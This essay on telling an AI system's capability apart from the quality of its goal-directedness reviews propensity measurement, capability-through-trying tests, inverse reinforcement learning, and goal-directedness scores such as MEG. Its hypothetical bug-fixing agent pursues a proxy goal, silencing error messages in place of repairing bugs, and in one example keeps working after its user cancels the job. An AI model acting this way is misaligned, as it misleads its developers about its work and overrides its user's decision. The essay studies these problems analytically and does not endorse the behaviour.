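# Separating capability gains from gains in the quality of an AI system's goal-directedness

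## What is being separated: ability, goals and how goals are pursued

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Capability, or ability, is what the system would reliably succeed at if it tried. These properties are different, at least in principle, but both affect how often the system succeeds.

Suppose a software agent's task is to repair bugs in computer programs. An early version repairs 60% of the bugs in a test set, and a later version repairs 75% of the same bugs. The later version may well be the better programmer, but the gain could also have other causes. The early version may have had the same skill but stopped after its first failed attempt, in which case the gain comes from effort. Or it may have repaired a given bug on one run and, with identical instructions, reformatted the file instead on the next, in which case the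 gain comes from more consistent pursuit of the goal. Or it may have been pursuing a slightly different goal, such as making the error message disappear, which coincides with a real repair about 60% of the time. The later version's goal would then be closer to the one its developers set, with no change in skill or effort.

The scores cannot show which of these readings is right. This matters because if the early version already had the skill, a better prompt might have led it to use that skill, and anyone who took 60% as the limit of its ability underestimated it.

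### Abilities, tendencies and goals

A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. That is roughly how Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make it exact. They start from a standard model in psychometrics, in which the chance of success on a task is

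P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When θ equals b the chance is one half. More capability always helps.

Propensities don't work like that. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Success therefore requires a level of risk aversion inside a band, with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the formula becomes a product of one rising and one falling curve (times a constant that brings the peak up to 1):

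P ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the model reduces to the capability model. Formally, then, a capability is a propensity that a system can never have too much of.

To measure propensities separately from ability, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that a lack of skill should rarely cause a failure. They also found that propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone, which is some evidence that the distinction is real. The method depends on judging how much of a propensity each question calls for. Romero and colleagues had one language model write questions for 28 propensities and another rate them on a seven-level scale without seeing the intended range. The rater matched both ends of the range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends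 for 83.2%. The 28 propensities include conscientiousness and need for achievement, but not goal-directedness itself.

A goal is the outcome a system's behaviour aims at. It is easily confused with policy and return, two terms from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and return is the total reward a policy collects on a task. An observer can in principle record a policy by running the system many times and counting what it does, and can add up the return, but the goal has to be established separately. For example, an agent rewarded for repairs may instead aim to silence error messages. It still collects reward whenever a silenced message coincides with a repair, so its return alone doesn't reveal its goal.

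According to Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, people are instrumentally rational, or means-end rational, when they take the necessary and effective means to their ends. Someone who has decided to give up smoking but keeps buying cigarettes falls short of this standard. The standard applies whatever the ends are, so a careful poisoner can meet it, though Way points out that one ought not to take the means to a wicked end. Instrumental rationality depends partly on ability, so it isn't exactly the property that a measure of goal-directedness should capture. An agent has to both find effective means and use them, and it can fail to find them because it lacks ability or fail to use them because it lacks something else.

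### Four aspects of quality

The quality of a system's goal-directedness is how it pursues a goal, as distinct from how able it is. Goal-directedness covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

*Extent* is the share of a system's relevant ability that it applies to a goal. A bug-repairing agent has low extent if it could test its repair but submits the code untested.

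*Consistency* is the degree to which a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. An agent that makes the same wrong edit on every run is perfectly consistent, so greater consistency raises the score only when the repeated behaviour is correct.

*Persistence* is whether the system keeps the same goal over time and under changed conditions. A persistent agent would still be working towards a repair three hours into the job, or after a user messages it about something unrelated. An agent can be consistent without being persistent, for instance if it abandons the task at the same point every time.

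*Coherence of preference* is whether the system's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. An agent that picks fast code over readable code, readable code over short code, and short code over fast code has no such ranking. *Structural Rationality* (Kiesewetter and Worsnip) describes many standard cases of irrationality as mental states that fail to cohere with one another, and circular preferences fit that description.

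If Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are right about what distinguishes a capability, persistence, at least, looks more like a propensity, because an agent can have too much of it. For example, an agent that keeps pursuing a repair after its user has cancelled the job is too persistent.

### Whether competence is part of having a goal

Separating ability from goals assumes that a system can have a goal and be bad at reaching it. Accounts of agency differ on whether, and to what extent, this is possible.

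In the intentional stance, proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and checks whether this assumption predicts its behaviour. On this instrumentalist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, ascribing mental states is appropriate when doing so supports successful predictions. A system therefore needs some competence to have a goal at all. If a chess program moves at random, an observer has no reason to suppose that it aims to win, because supposing so doesn't help predict its moves. Above that low threshold, a weak player and a strong player have the same goal, and the observer attributes the difference between them to what they believe about the board.

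The standard theory in the philosophy of action does not require competence. It holds that something is an intentional action when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. A desire to win is still a desire to win even if it causes a terrible move. Most of the theory's defenders are realists about these states, meaning that the agent must actually have them, whether or not it is useful to suppose so. This makes evidence harder to get, because one has to know what is going on inside the agent, and philosophers have not settled what it would take for an animal to have the relevant states, let alone a machine.

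In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung takes a different approach and divides agency into five dimensions, each a matter of degree: goal-directedness, autonomy (functioning without outside intervention), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). Following Dennett, Dung holds that minimal goal-directedness requires only that a system seek out certain states in many situations and maintain them against disturbances, a test that bacteria meet but pocket calculators don't. A high level requires that the system represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and use this to calculate the expected value of each action. A system that acts from habit instead stores the values of the actions themselves, without doing this calculation.

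Dung's account gives efficacy and planning their own dimensions, so it allows for a system with definite goals and little power to achieve them. But its measures of goal-directedness and planning still depend partly on ability. Working out expected values is itself a skill, so the upper part of the goal-directedness scale partly measures skill. One of the tests Dung suggests for long-term planning is whether the system acts effectively on its long-term goals at the expense of less important short-term ones, and a system might fail that test simply because it is incompetent.

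*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses twentieth-century theories that count a system as goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances along the way. (They call this compensation "persistence", a narrower use of the word than the one above.) Because these theories infer goals from success, they struggle with systems that have a goal but never reach it, such as a machine with badly tuned feedback that overshoots its target every time. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching alone doesn't show whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird. The natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, but Tugby argues that the most obvious ways of turning this reply into a definition either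 run into counterexamples or become empty.

Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems the right goals, have tended to divide competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can get towards its goal, such as the range of opponents it can beat at chess. *Efficiency* is how fast it gets there, such as how many moves it takes to win. The literature mostly requires only enough ideal accomplishment for the goal to show in the system's behaviour, and accounts based on a system's internal structure do not require even that. In accounts based on behaviour, efficiency generally rises with goal-directedness, since a system that fits the intentional stance well will move towards its goal about as directly as its beliefs allow.

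This makes the two harder to separate. A shorter route to checkmate is a gain in skill by any ordinary standard, and on these accounts it is also a gain in goal-directedness. But Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" gives a reason to doubt the link between efficiency and goal-directedness. This proposed design picks at random from the top few per cent of available actions instead of always taking the best one, in the hope of still achieving the goal with fewer harmful side effects. It deliberately gives up efficiency, and it is unclear whether that makes it less goal-directed or just differently designed.

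### Ability defined through trying

Capability is harder to measure than the large and established practice of testing models might suggest, because performance can change while competence stays the same. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by Harding and Sharadin, illustrates this with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. When he is distracted or the light is poor, he may get some wrong, although he is as competent as before. Similarly, changing the wording of a prompt can raise a language model's score considerably, and the natural description is that the new prompt brought out an ability the model already had.

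Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do X if, under some set of background conditions (such as a prompting method and a way of sampling its outputs), it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to do X. They say a model is "trying" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, and they don't claim that the model has a will.

They also offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do X. If it is, changing the parts of the input that matter to X should change its output, and changing the other parts should not. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 plus 34 and gets 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rephrasing the question should not. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is. The answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not trying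 to add and its correct answer is no evidence that it can. To evaluate a model using this test, the evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model was not trying, and measures how reliably it succeeds on the rest.

If ability is defined by what happens when a system tries, measuring it requires an assumption about effort. The early version of the bug-repairing agent, for example, repaired 60 of 100 bugs. An evaluator who judges that it tried every time will put its ability at 60%. A second evaluator, who decides that it wasn't attempting a repair on 20 of the 40 failures, will exclude those and get 60 out of 80, or 75%. A third, who excludes all 40 failures, will get 100% from the same record. By the second evaluator's estimate, if the later version tried on all 100 bugs, its ability is also 75% and the entire improvement was in effort.

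Harding and Sharadin recognise much of this. They want the test for trying to be fixed in advance, which at least prevents the evaluator from choosing what to discard to suit the result. They warn against confident claims about ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also concede that behaviour can never fully determine whether a model was trying, so answering that question may require examining its internal workings. On some tasks, including their example of translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the half of the test that relies on irrelevant changes can't be applied.

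Another limitation seems more serious here. The test classifies each output as a try or a non-try, but an agent can apply its ability to a greater or lesser extent. An agent that applies half of its skill to every bug might pass the test every time, because its output changes when the bug changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. The evaluator would then discard no outputs and would record low effort as low ability. The phrase "some set of background conditions" offers partial protection, because the evaluator can keep looking for a prompt that gets more out of the agent. But such a prompt may exist even if the evaluator fails to find it.

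### One score, two factors

In an essay built around a small survey on intelligence and coherence, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggests that the capability an entity effectively brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. He offers this only as a rough idea, but it shows why we can't tell from a single score how much capability an agent has and how coherently it applies it. The figures below are made up for the bug-repairing agent.

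| | Total capability | Fraction applied coherently | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Later version, if only skill grew | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Later version, if only application grew | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Later version, if skill grew and coherence fell | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last row is the kind of case that interested Sohl-Dickstein. He suspects that more intelligent entities are less coherent, but allows that they may still become more effective if their raw capability grows fast enough. He adds that experiments can resolve the matter by measuring effective capability directly. That measurement alone would show whether the product has risen, but not which factor changed. The rise from 0.60 to 0.75 fixes only the combined growth, a factor of 1.25, which could be split between the two columns in any way. Separating the factors requires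 measuring one of them independently. The block-building tests attempt this by comparing an agent's results with what its separately measured abilities would allow.

Even as a rough model, the product leaves things out. "Applied coherently" combines extent and consistency, although an agent can use half its capability on every run or all of it on every second run. The product also has no factor for pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that uses all its capability to silence error messages instead of repairing the faults is still applying that capability coherently. The two factors may not be independent, either. Noticing that one has drifted off the task and getting back to it is a skill, so an agent that gets better at it has gained an ability, but the gain appears in the second factor.

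## Inferring goals from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in a corridor to illustrate a way of scoring goal-directedness from behaviour. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The mouse may want the cheese but be misled by its nose one time in five, or it may always know where the cheese is and not care much about getting it. An observer who only counts turns can't tell these explanations apart, because both produce the same 80%.

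*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring the reward function from the policy. A machine can use IRL to learn what people want by watching them. If it only copied their policy, it could do no better than they do, but with a reward function it can outperform them and perform the task in new environments.

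To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues that reward. Most IRL methods assume that the agent acts optimally, apart from random slips in some cases. Neither assumption fits people, who depart from rationality in systematic ways, such as forgetting things, overweighting losses and changing their minds as a deadline approaches. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how much an observer can infer about the agent's reward without knowing how rational the agent is.

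### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality, biases and limitations. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

They make the observer's job as easy as possible by supposing that it knows the environment and the whole policy, so it can already predict everything the agent will do. (Their policies are deterministic, but they note that the set-up can also represent pseudo-random behaviour, which is what the mouse needs.)

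Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because one possible planner p returns π whatever the reward. Here are some of the planner-reward pairs that produce the mouse's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What the mouse would be |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action 80% of the time | Cheese is good | A cheese-lover that makes mistakes |
| Picks the worse action 80% of the time | Cheese is bad | A cheese-hater that is worse than useless at avoiding it |
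| Always picks the best action | 1 for whatever the mouse did, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational, and wanting exactly what it did |
| Always picks the worst action | −1 for whatever the mouse did, 0 for anything else | Perfectly anti-rational |
| Produces the 80% pattern regardless of reward | 0 for everything | A mouse that wants nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the bottom three rows degenerate. Each pair is the policy in another form, with all the information moved into the reward or the planner.

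Some ambiguity in IRL is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Some can be resolved, because reward functions that look alike in one environment can be told apart by watching the agent act optimally in others. The ambiguity here is worse because it remains even when the observer knows the agent's entire policy, so more observation can't resolve it. This matters in practice because, whatever a machine does to serve the agent, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have achieved) is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues.

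This scheme puts the goal in the reward and the competence in the planner, so the theorem bears directly on whether the two can be separated. The planner also combines ability with effort. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that makes little effort both have a planner that picks the better action 80% of the time, so an observer who found the right row of the table would still not know whether the mouse lacked ability or effort.

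### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that a preference for simplicity (Occam's razor) isn't enough to rule out the silly explanations among these, although it does resolve many similar impossibility results.

Simplicity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one short added instruction, "run the planner on the reward", so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy also needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair. For example, the pair that rewards whatever the mouse did adds "return 1 if this is the action the policy takes, otherwise 0" and a planner that searches for the highest number. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

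Simplicity also doesn't determine whether an agent is seeking an outcome or avoiding it. Negating both the reward and the planner reverses the goal but leaves the behaviour unchanged, and it barely lengthens the program. An agent that wants cheese but makes mistakes is therefore about as simple as one that hates cheese but keeps reaching it by mistake.

They also conjecture that, for human beings, the explanation people would accept is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers, which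 suggests that the accepted explanation contains information that isn't in the policy. The argument seems much weaker for the mouse, because "wants cheese, misses one time in five" is a short program. In that case, the only problem is that simplicity doesn't clearly favour the accepted explanation.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for it, the right pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and limit their claim to languages that can express operations like negation and "find the maximum" briefly. They also try other measures of complexity, but counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Penalising only complex rewards favours the mouse that wants nothing, and penalising only complex planners favours the mouse that wants whatever it did. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would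 exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would probably allow hybrids that use one trick in half of the situations and another in the rest.

What they call *normative assumptions* would help. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that one can't learn from observation alone. A few modest ones rule out several explanations of the mouse's behaviour. If its reward depends on getting cheese and not on which way it turned, we can rule out a mouse that simply wants whatever it did. If mice don't reliably choose the worst option, we can rule out the anti-rational planners. If hungry mice like cheese, we can also rule out a mouse that wants nothing. That leaves a mouse that wants cheese and sometimes misses it, though we still don't know why it misses.

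Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what other evidence an observer might use. Alice has a full house, and the only hand that beats her is an unlikely four tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite rewards. An observer could tell which explanation is right by reading the procedure in her head, if they knew what its symbols meant. They could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, although Armstrong and Mindermann caution that interpreting people this way already involves many normative assumptions.

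### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Whereas IRL is used to find the goal that a system is optimising, MacDermott and colleagues measure the extent to which a system is optimising a goal that the observer proposes. Following Dennett's intentional stance, they count a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function helps to predict its behaviour. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

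To calculate it for the mouse, the observer first proposes a utility function of +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability q has an expected utility of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Expected utility can therefore range from −1 to 1, and the 80% mouse has 0.6. The whole range matters because comparing the mouse only with a perfect cheese-finder would mean assuming that only perfect agents have goals.

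For each attainable utility, the observer then takes the most random policy that achieves it, as measured by entropy. The observer does this to predict only what the goal and the level of success imply. For example, a mouse that tosses a coin and one that always turns left both have an expected utility of 0. The coin-tosser is more random, so the observer uses it as the model for that level. At that level of success, liking cheese gives no reason to expect constant left turns.

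When there is a single decision, these most-random policies all have the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where s is the situation, d is the action and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At zero the agent acts at random, as β grows it picks the better action more and more reliably, and when β is negative it tends to pick the worse one. For the mouse, the chance of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69 (the logarithms are natural ones).

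Finally, the observer checks how well this model predicts the mouse and subtracts what guessing would have achieved. Prediction quality is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did. The best model scores

0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

and a coin-toss prediction scores log ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its model scores 0 and its MEG is 0.69, the maximum.

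Here is the same calculation for mice with other success rates.

| Moves towards cheese | Expected utility | β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1.0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly and then steeply. A mouse that succeeds four times in five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum.

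When an agent makes a series of decisions, each action also affects what it can do later. MacDermott and colleagues therefore value an action by its immediate utility plus the utility an equally noisy agent would get afterwards. They then adjust β step by step, raising it while the real agent does better than the model and lowering it while the real agent does worse. Prediction quality has a single peak in β, so this procedure finds the best value. When the observer doesn't know which utility function to propose, the algorithm searches over a class of them and reports the highest score.

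MEG avoids most of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs because it includes assumptions of the kind they asked for. It allows only planners that differ in β. With a reward of zero, such a planner predicts a 50% success rate, so the absence of a goal can't explain a rate of 80%. Utility depends only on the cheese, not on the turns, which rules out the explanation that the mouse wanted to make whatever turns it made. If utility could depend on the actions themselves, and the class of utility functions were rich enough, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be very informative.

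### Three proved properties and a perfect pessimiser

MacDermott and colleagues prove three results about MEG. The first is that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. A shortcut that fixes β at 1 and uses the utility function directly lacks this property. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the shortcut's prediction quality is −0.13 when cheese is worth 1, and it improves to −0.018 when the value of cheese and the penalty for missing it are both doubled.

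They also prove that MEG is at least zero, the score of a policy that acts purely at random, and at most the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one. A mouse that faces two left-or-right decisions can therefore score up to 1.39, twice the limit for one decision. Raw scores are comparable only between systems that face the same problem. If the task is lengthened, a system's score may rise without the system becoming more goal-directed.

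Finally, MEG is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. For example, the mouse isn't goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather, whatever it does.

In the bottom row of the table above, a mouse that never goes near the cheese surprisingly gets the full 0.69. This is because the proof that MEG ignores scale also covers multiplication by a negative number, which turns a utility function that rewards finding the cheese into one that penalises it. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a performance was an accident, and that never finding the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always finding it. They add that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative sign to policies that do worse than random. The sign seems essential for comparing two versions of a system, because a mouse that went from finding the cheese 20% of the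 time to 80% would have reversed its apparent goal with no change in its MEG.

Another theorem shows that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that cares about next week's state will also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting until next week, but may mistake the intermediate state for the system's final goal.

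### Two experiments on a cliff edge

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They calculated one MEG score for this reward function and another for the best-fitting utility function they could find with a small neural network.

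One experiment made a good policy act at random a fixed share of the time. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, the MEG score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and from 70% upwards it stayed below 0.01. The score for the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. So MEG falls as behaviour gets more random, as it should. But the experimenters added the randomness by hand, and the result is the same whether one interprets it as clumsiness or as indifference.

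In the other experiment the policy was always optimal and the goal got bigger, from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier. This is right overall, although the score rises slightly at the last step. Their explanation is that many policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. The other score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so it appears to be aiming only for those.

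The agent pursues its goal perfectly in all four rows, yet its score for that goal halves. A drop in MEG can therefore come from the task, with no change in the agent's ability or in how it pursues the goal. If the experiments used the same settings, acting at random only 10% of the time lowers the score for the original one-square goal from 37.8 to 2.4. This is probably because MEG's model agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas an agent that errs at random is as likely to err at the cliff edge as anywhere else. The score seems to depend heavily on whether a system makes the same kind of mistakes as the model agent. These are small experiments in a single environment, and MacDermott and colleagues present them as preliminary.

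### A poor nose or a half-hearted mouse

Suppose one mouse is keen to find cheese but has a poor sense of smell. It always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time. Another mouse has a perfect sense of smell but is half-hearted. It follows its nose on 60% of trials and wanders at random on the other 40%, finding the cheese on half of those, so it also reaches the cheese on 60% + 20% = 80% of trials.

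Both mice have β = log 2 and a MEG of 0.19. The keen mouse lacks ability and the half-hearted mouse uses its ability only part of the time, but they score the same because MEG depends only on how often the mouse turns each way, given where the cheese is. "Rationality parameter" is therefore a slightly misleading name for β, since it isn't irrational for the keen mouse to rely on a poor sense of smell when it has nothing better to go on.

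An experimenter could distinguish them by making the smell so strong, for example with a much riper cheese, that even a subject with a poor sense of smell could tell which end it comes from.

| | Keen mouse, poor nose | Half-hearted mouse, perfect nose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cheese | 80% (MEG 0.19) | 80% (MEG 0.19) |
| Unmistakable smell | 100% (MEG 0.69) | 80% (MEG 0.19) |
| No smell at all | 50% (MEG 0) | 50% (MEG 0) |

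Taking the smell away would be useless, as the last row shows, because neither mouse can do anything without it. The intervention has to remove the suspected lack of ability. For the bug-repairing agent, that would mean telling it exactly where the fault is. If its success rate then rises sharply, it had been failing to find faults, and if the rate doesn't change, its failures have another cause.

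An observer who could record what each mouse smells wouldn't need to intervene. MEG can be calculated with the smell, rather than the cheese's real position, as the input to the decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats the two as separate variables in a two-step version of the mouse example. Measured this way, the keen mouse scores 0.69, since it always makes the best choice given what it smells, and the half-hearted mouse still scores 0.19. So MEG can separate ability from effort, but only if the observer counts the nose as part of the mouse's surroundings. To do that, the observer has to know which part of the system limits its success, which is most of what they wanted to find out.

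The intervention has similar limits. A keen mouse with a perfect nose and a bad memory might also stay at 80% when the smell gets stronger, and would then look half-hearted. To conclude that a mouse isn't trying, an observer must rule out every missing ability that could explain its score, and the list of those has no obvious end. A riper cheese may also be more appetising, in which case the half-hearted mouse would improve and look like a keen one with a poor nose. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because it holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, including this one. A mouse that hates cheese and has a sufficiently perverse planner fits all three rows of the table. The experiment distinguishes the two mice only if the observer already assumes that mice like cheese and don't try to fail.

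MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions in which the observer measured it, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work. Kenton and colleagues had earlier gone further in that direction by defining an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the workings of its environment change, but their definition is yes-or-no rather than a matter of degree. Calculating MEG also requires the observer to be able to run other policies in the same environment for comparison, so a record of behaviour is not enough.

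### Agents, devices and sparse rewards

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by listing how it responds to each input, with describing it as an agent, by naming a goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, but a program that plays the board game Go is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win, because describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device description, "heat when it's cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple.

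They give the two descriptions equal odds at the start and update on the system's behaviour by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all descriptions of that kind. Their agents choose a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε, so a system needn't be competent to count as an agent.

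One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classed it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds were about 98,000 to 1. The less efficient route produced higher odds, apparently because it was longer and hard to explain in any other way. This is some progress in separating ability from having a goal, but the odds measure the observer's confidence that the system is an agent and indicate little about how well or how fully it pursues the goal.

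In another of their trajectories, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The behaviour was clearly that of an agent if the model let agents change their minds occasionally, but otherwise the device description fitted better. An agent that lacks persistence can therefore look as if it has no goals if the observer hasn't allowed for changes of mind.

The method wouldn't help with the two mice. Each is best described as an agent with ε = 0.2. As with the thermostat, the two descriptions, "go where the smell is" and "get the cheese", fit the behaviour almost equally well.

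*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure intended to be easier to calculate. It defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. To estimate this ratio, Xu and Rivera generate policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from a reward function, the estimated ratio is c / (1 − c). A stricter version uses *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few events, on the theory that a policy has to look further ahead to do well on them.

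In 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was. Purposeful policies tended to keep moving and to keep more options open. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or piece of a word), and another learned from a single random token per sequence. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activity. On models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, the classifier still ranked the single-token version as the sparsest, followed by a ten-token version and then the every-token version.

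That result shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is related to goals, since learning from one token in a sequence is only loosely like wanting a distant outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, also identifies this link between sparsity and goal-directedness as a problem. Xu and Rivera call their own definition preliminary.

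Their ratio is less useful than MEG for separating capability from goal-directedness, because its definition includes near-optimal performance, so an agent that pursues a goal incompetently will tend to score low. The ratio also needs environments with some structure. In the mouse's corridor, if each turn in each situation has an independent random reward, "always go to the cheese" and "always go left" are equally likely to be optimal. Both get a ratio of 1, which is what one would assign before seeing any behaviour.

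### How far behaviour predicts behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) grant the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, and ask how much an observer can then infer about what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent always does what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

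Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also matters. In the observed population, A gives a good outcome 40% of the time and B 60%, so the system prefers B. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree exactly about everything in the original population. Under one, B is better for the new patients, by 80% to 20%, while under the other, A is better, by 80% to 40%. An observer can't tell from the system's past behaviour which set of beliefs it has, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

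The paper proves exactly when an observer can rule out at least one action under an intervention like this. Ruling out an action is easier when the condition the intervention imposes was already common in the original environment, and observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much behaviour it has recorded.

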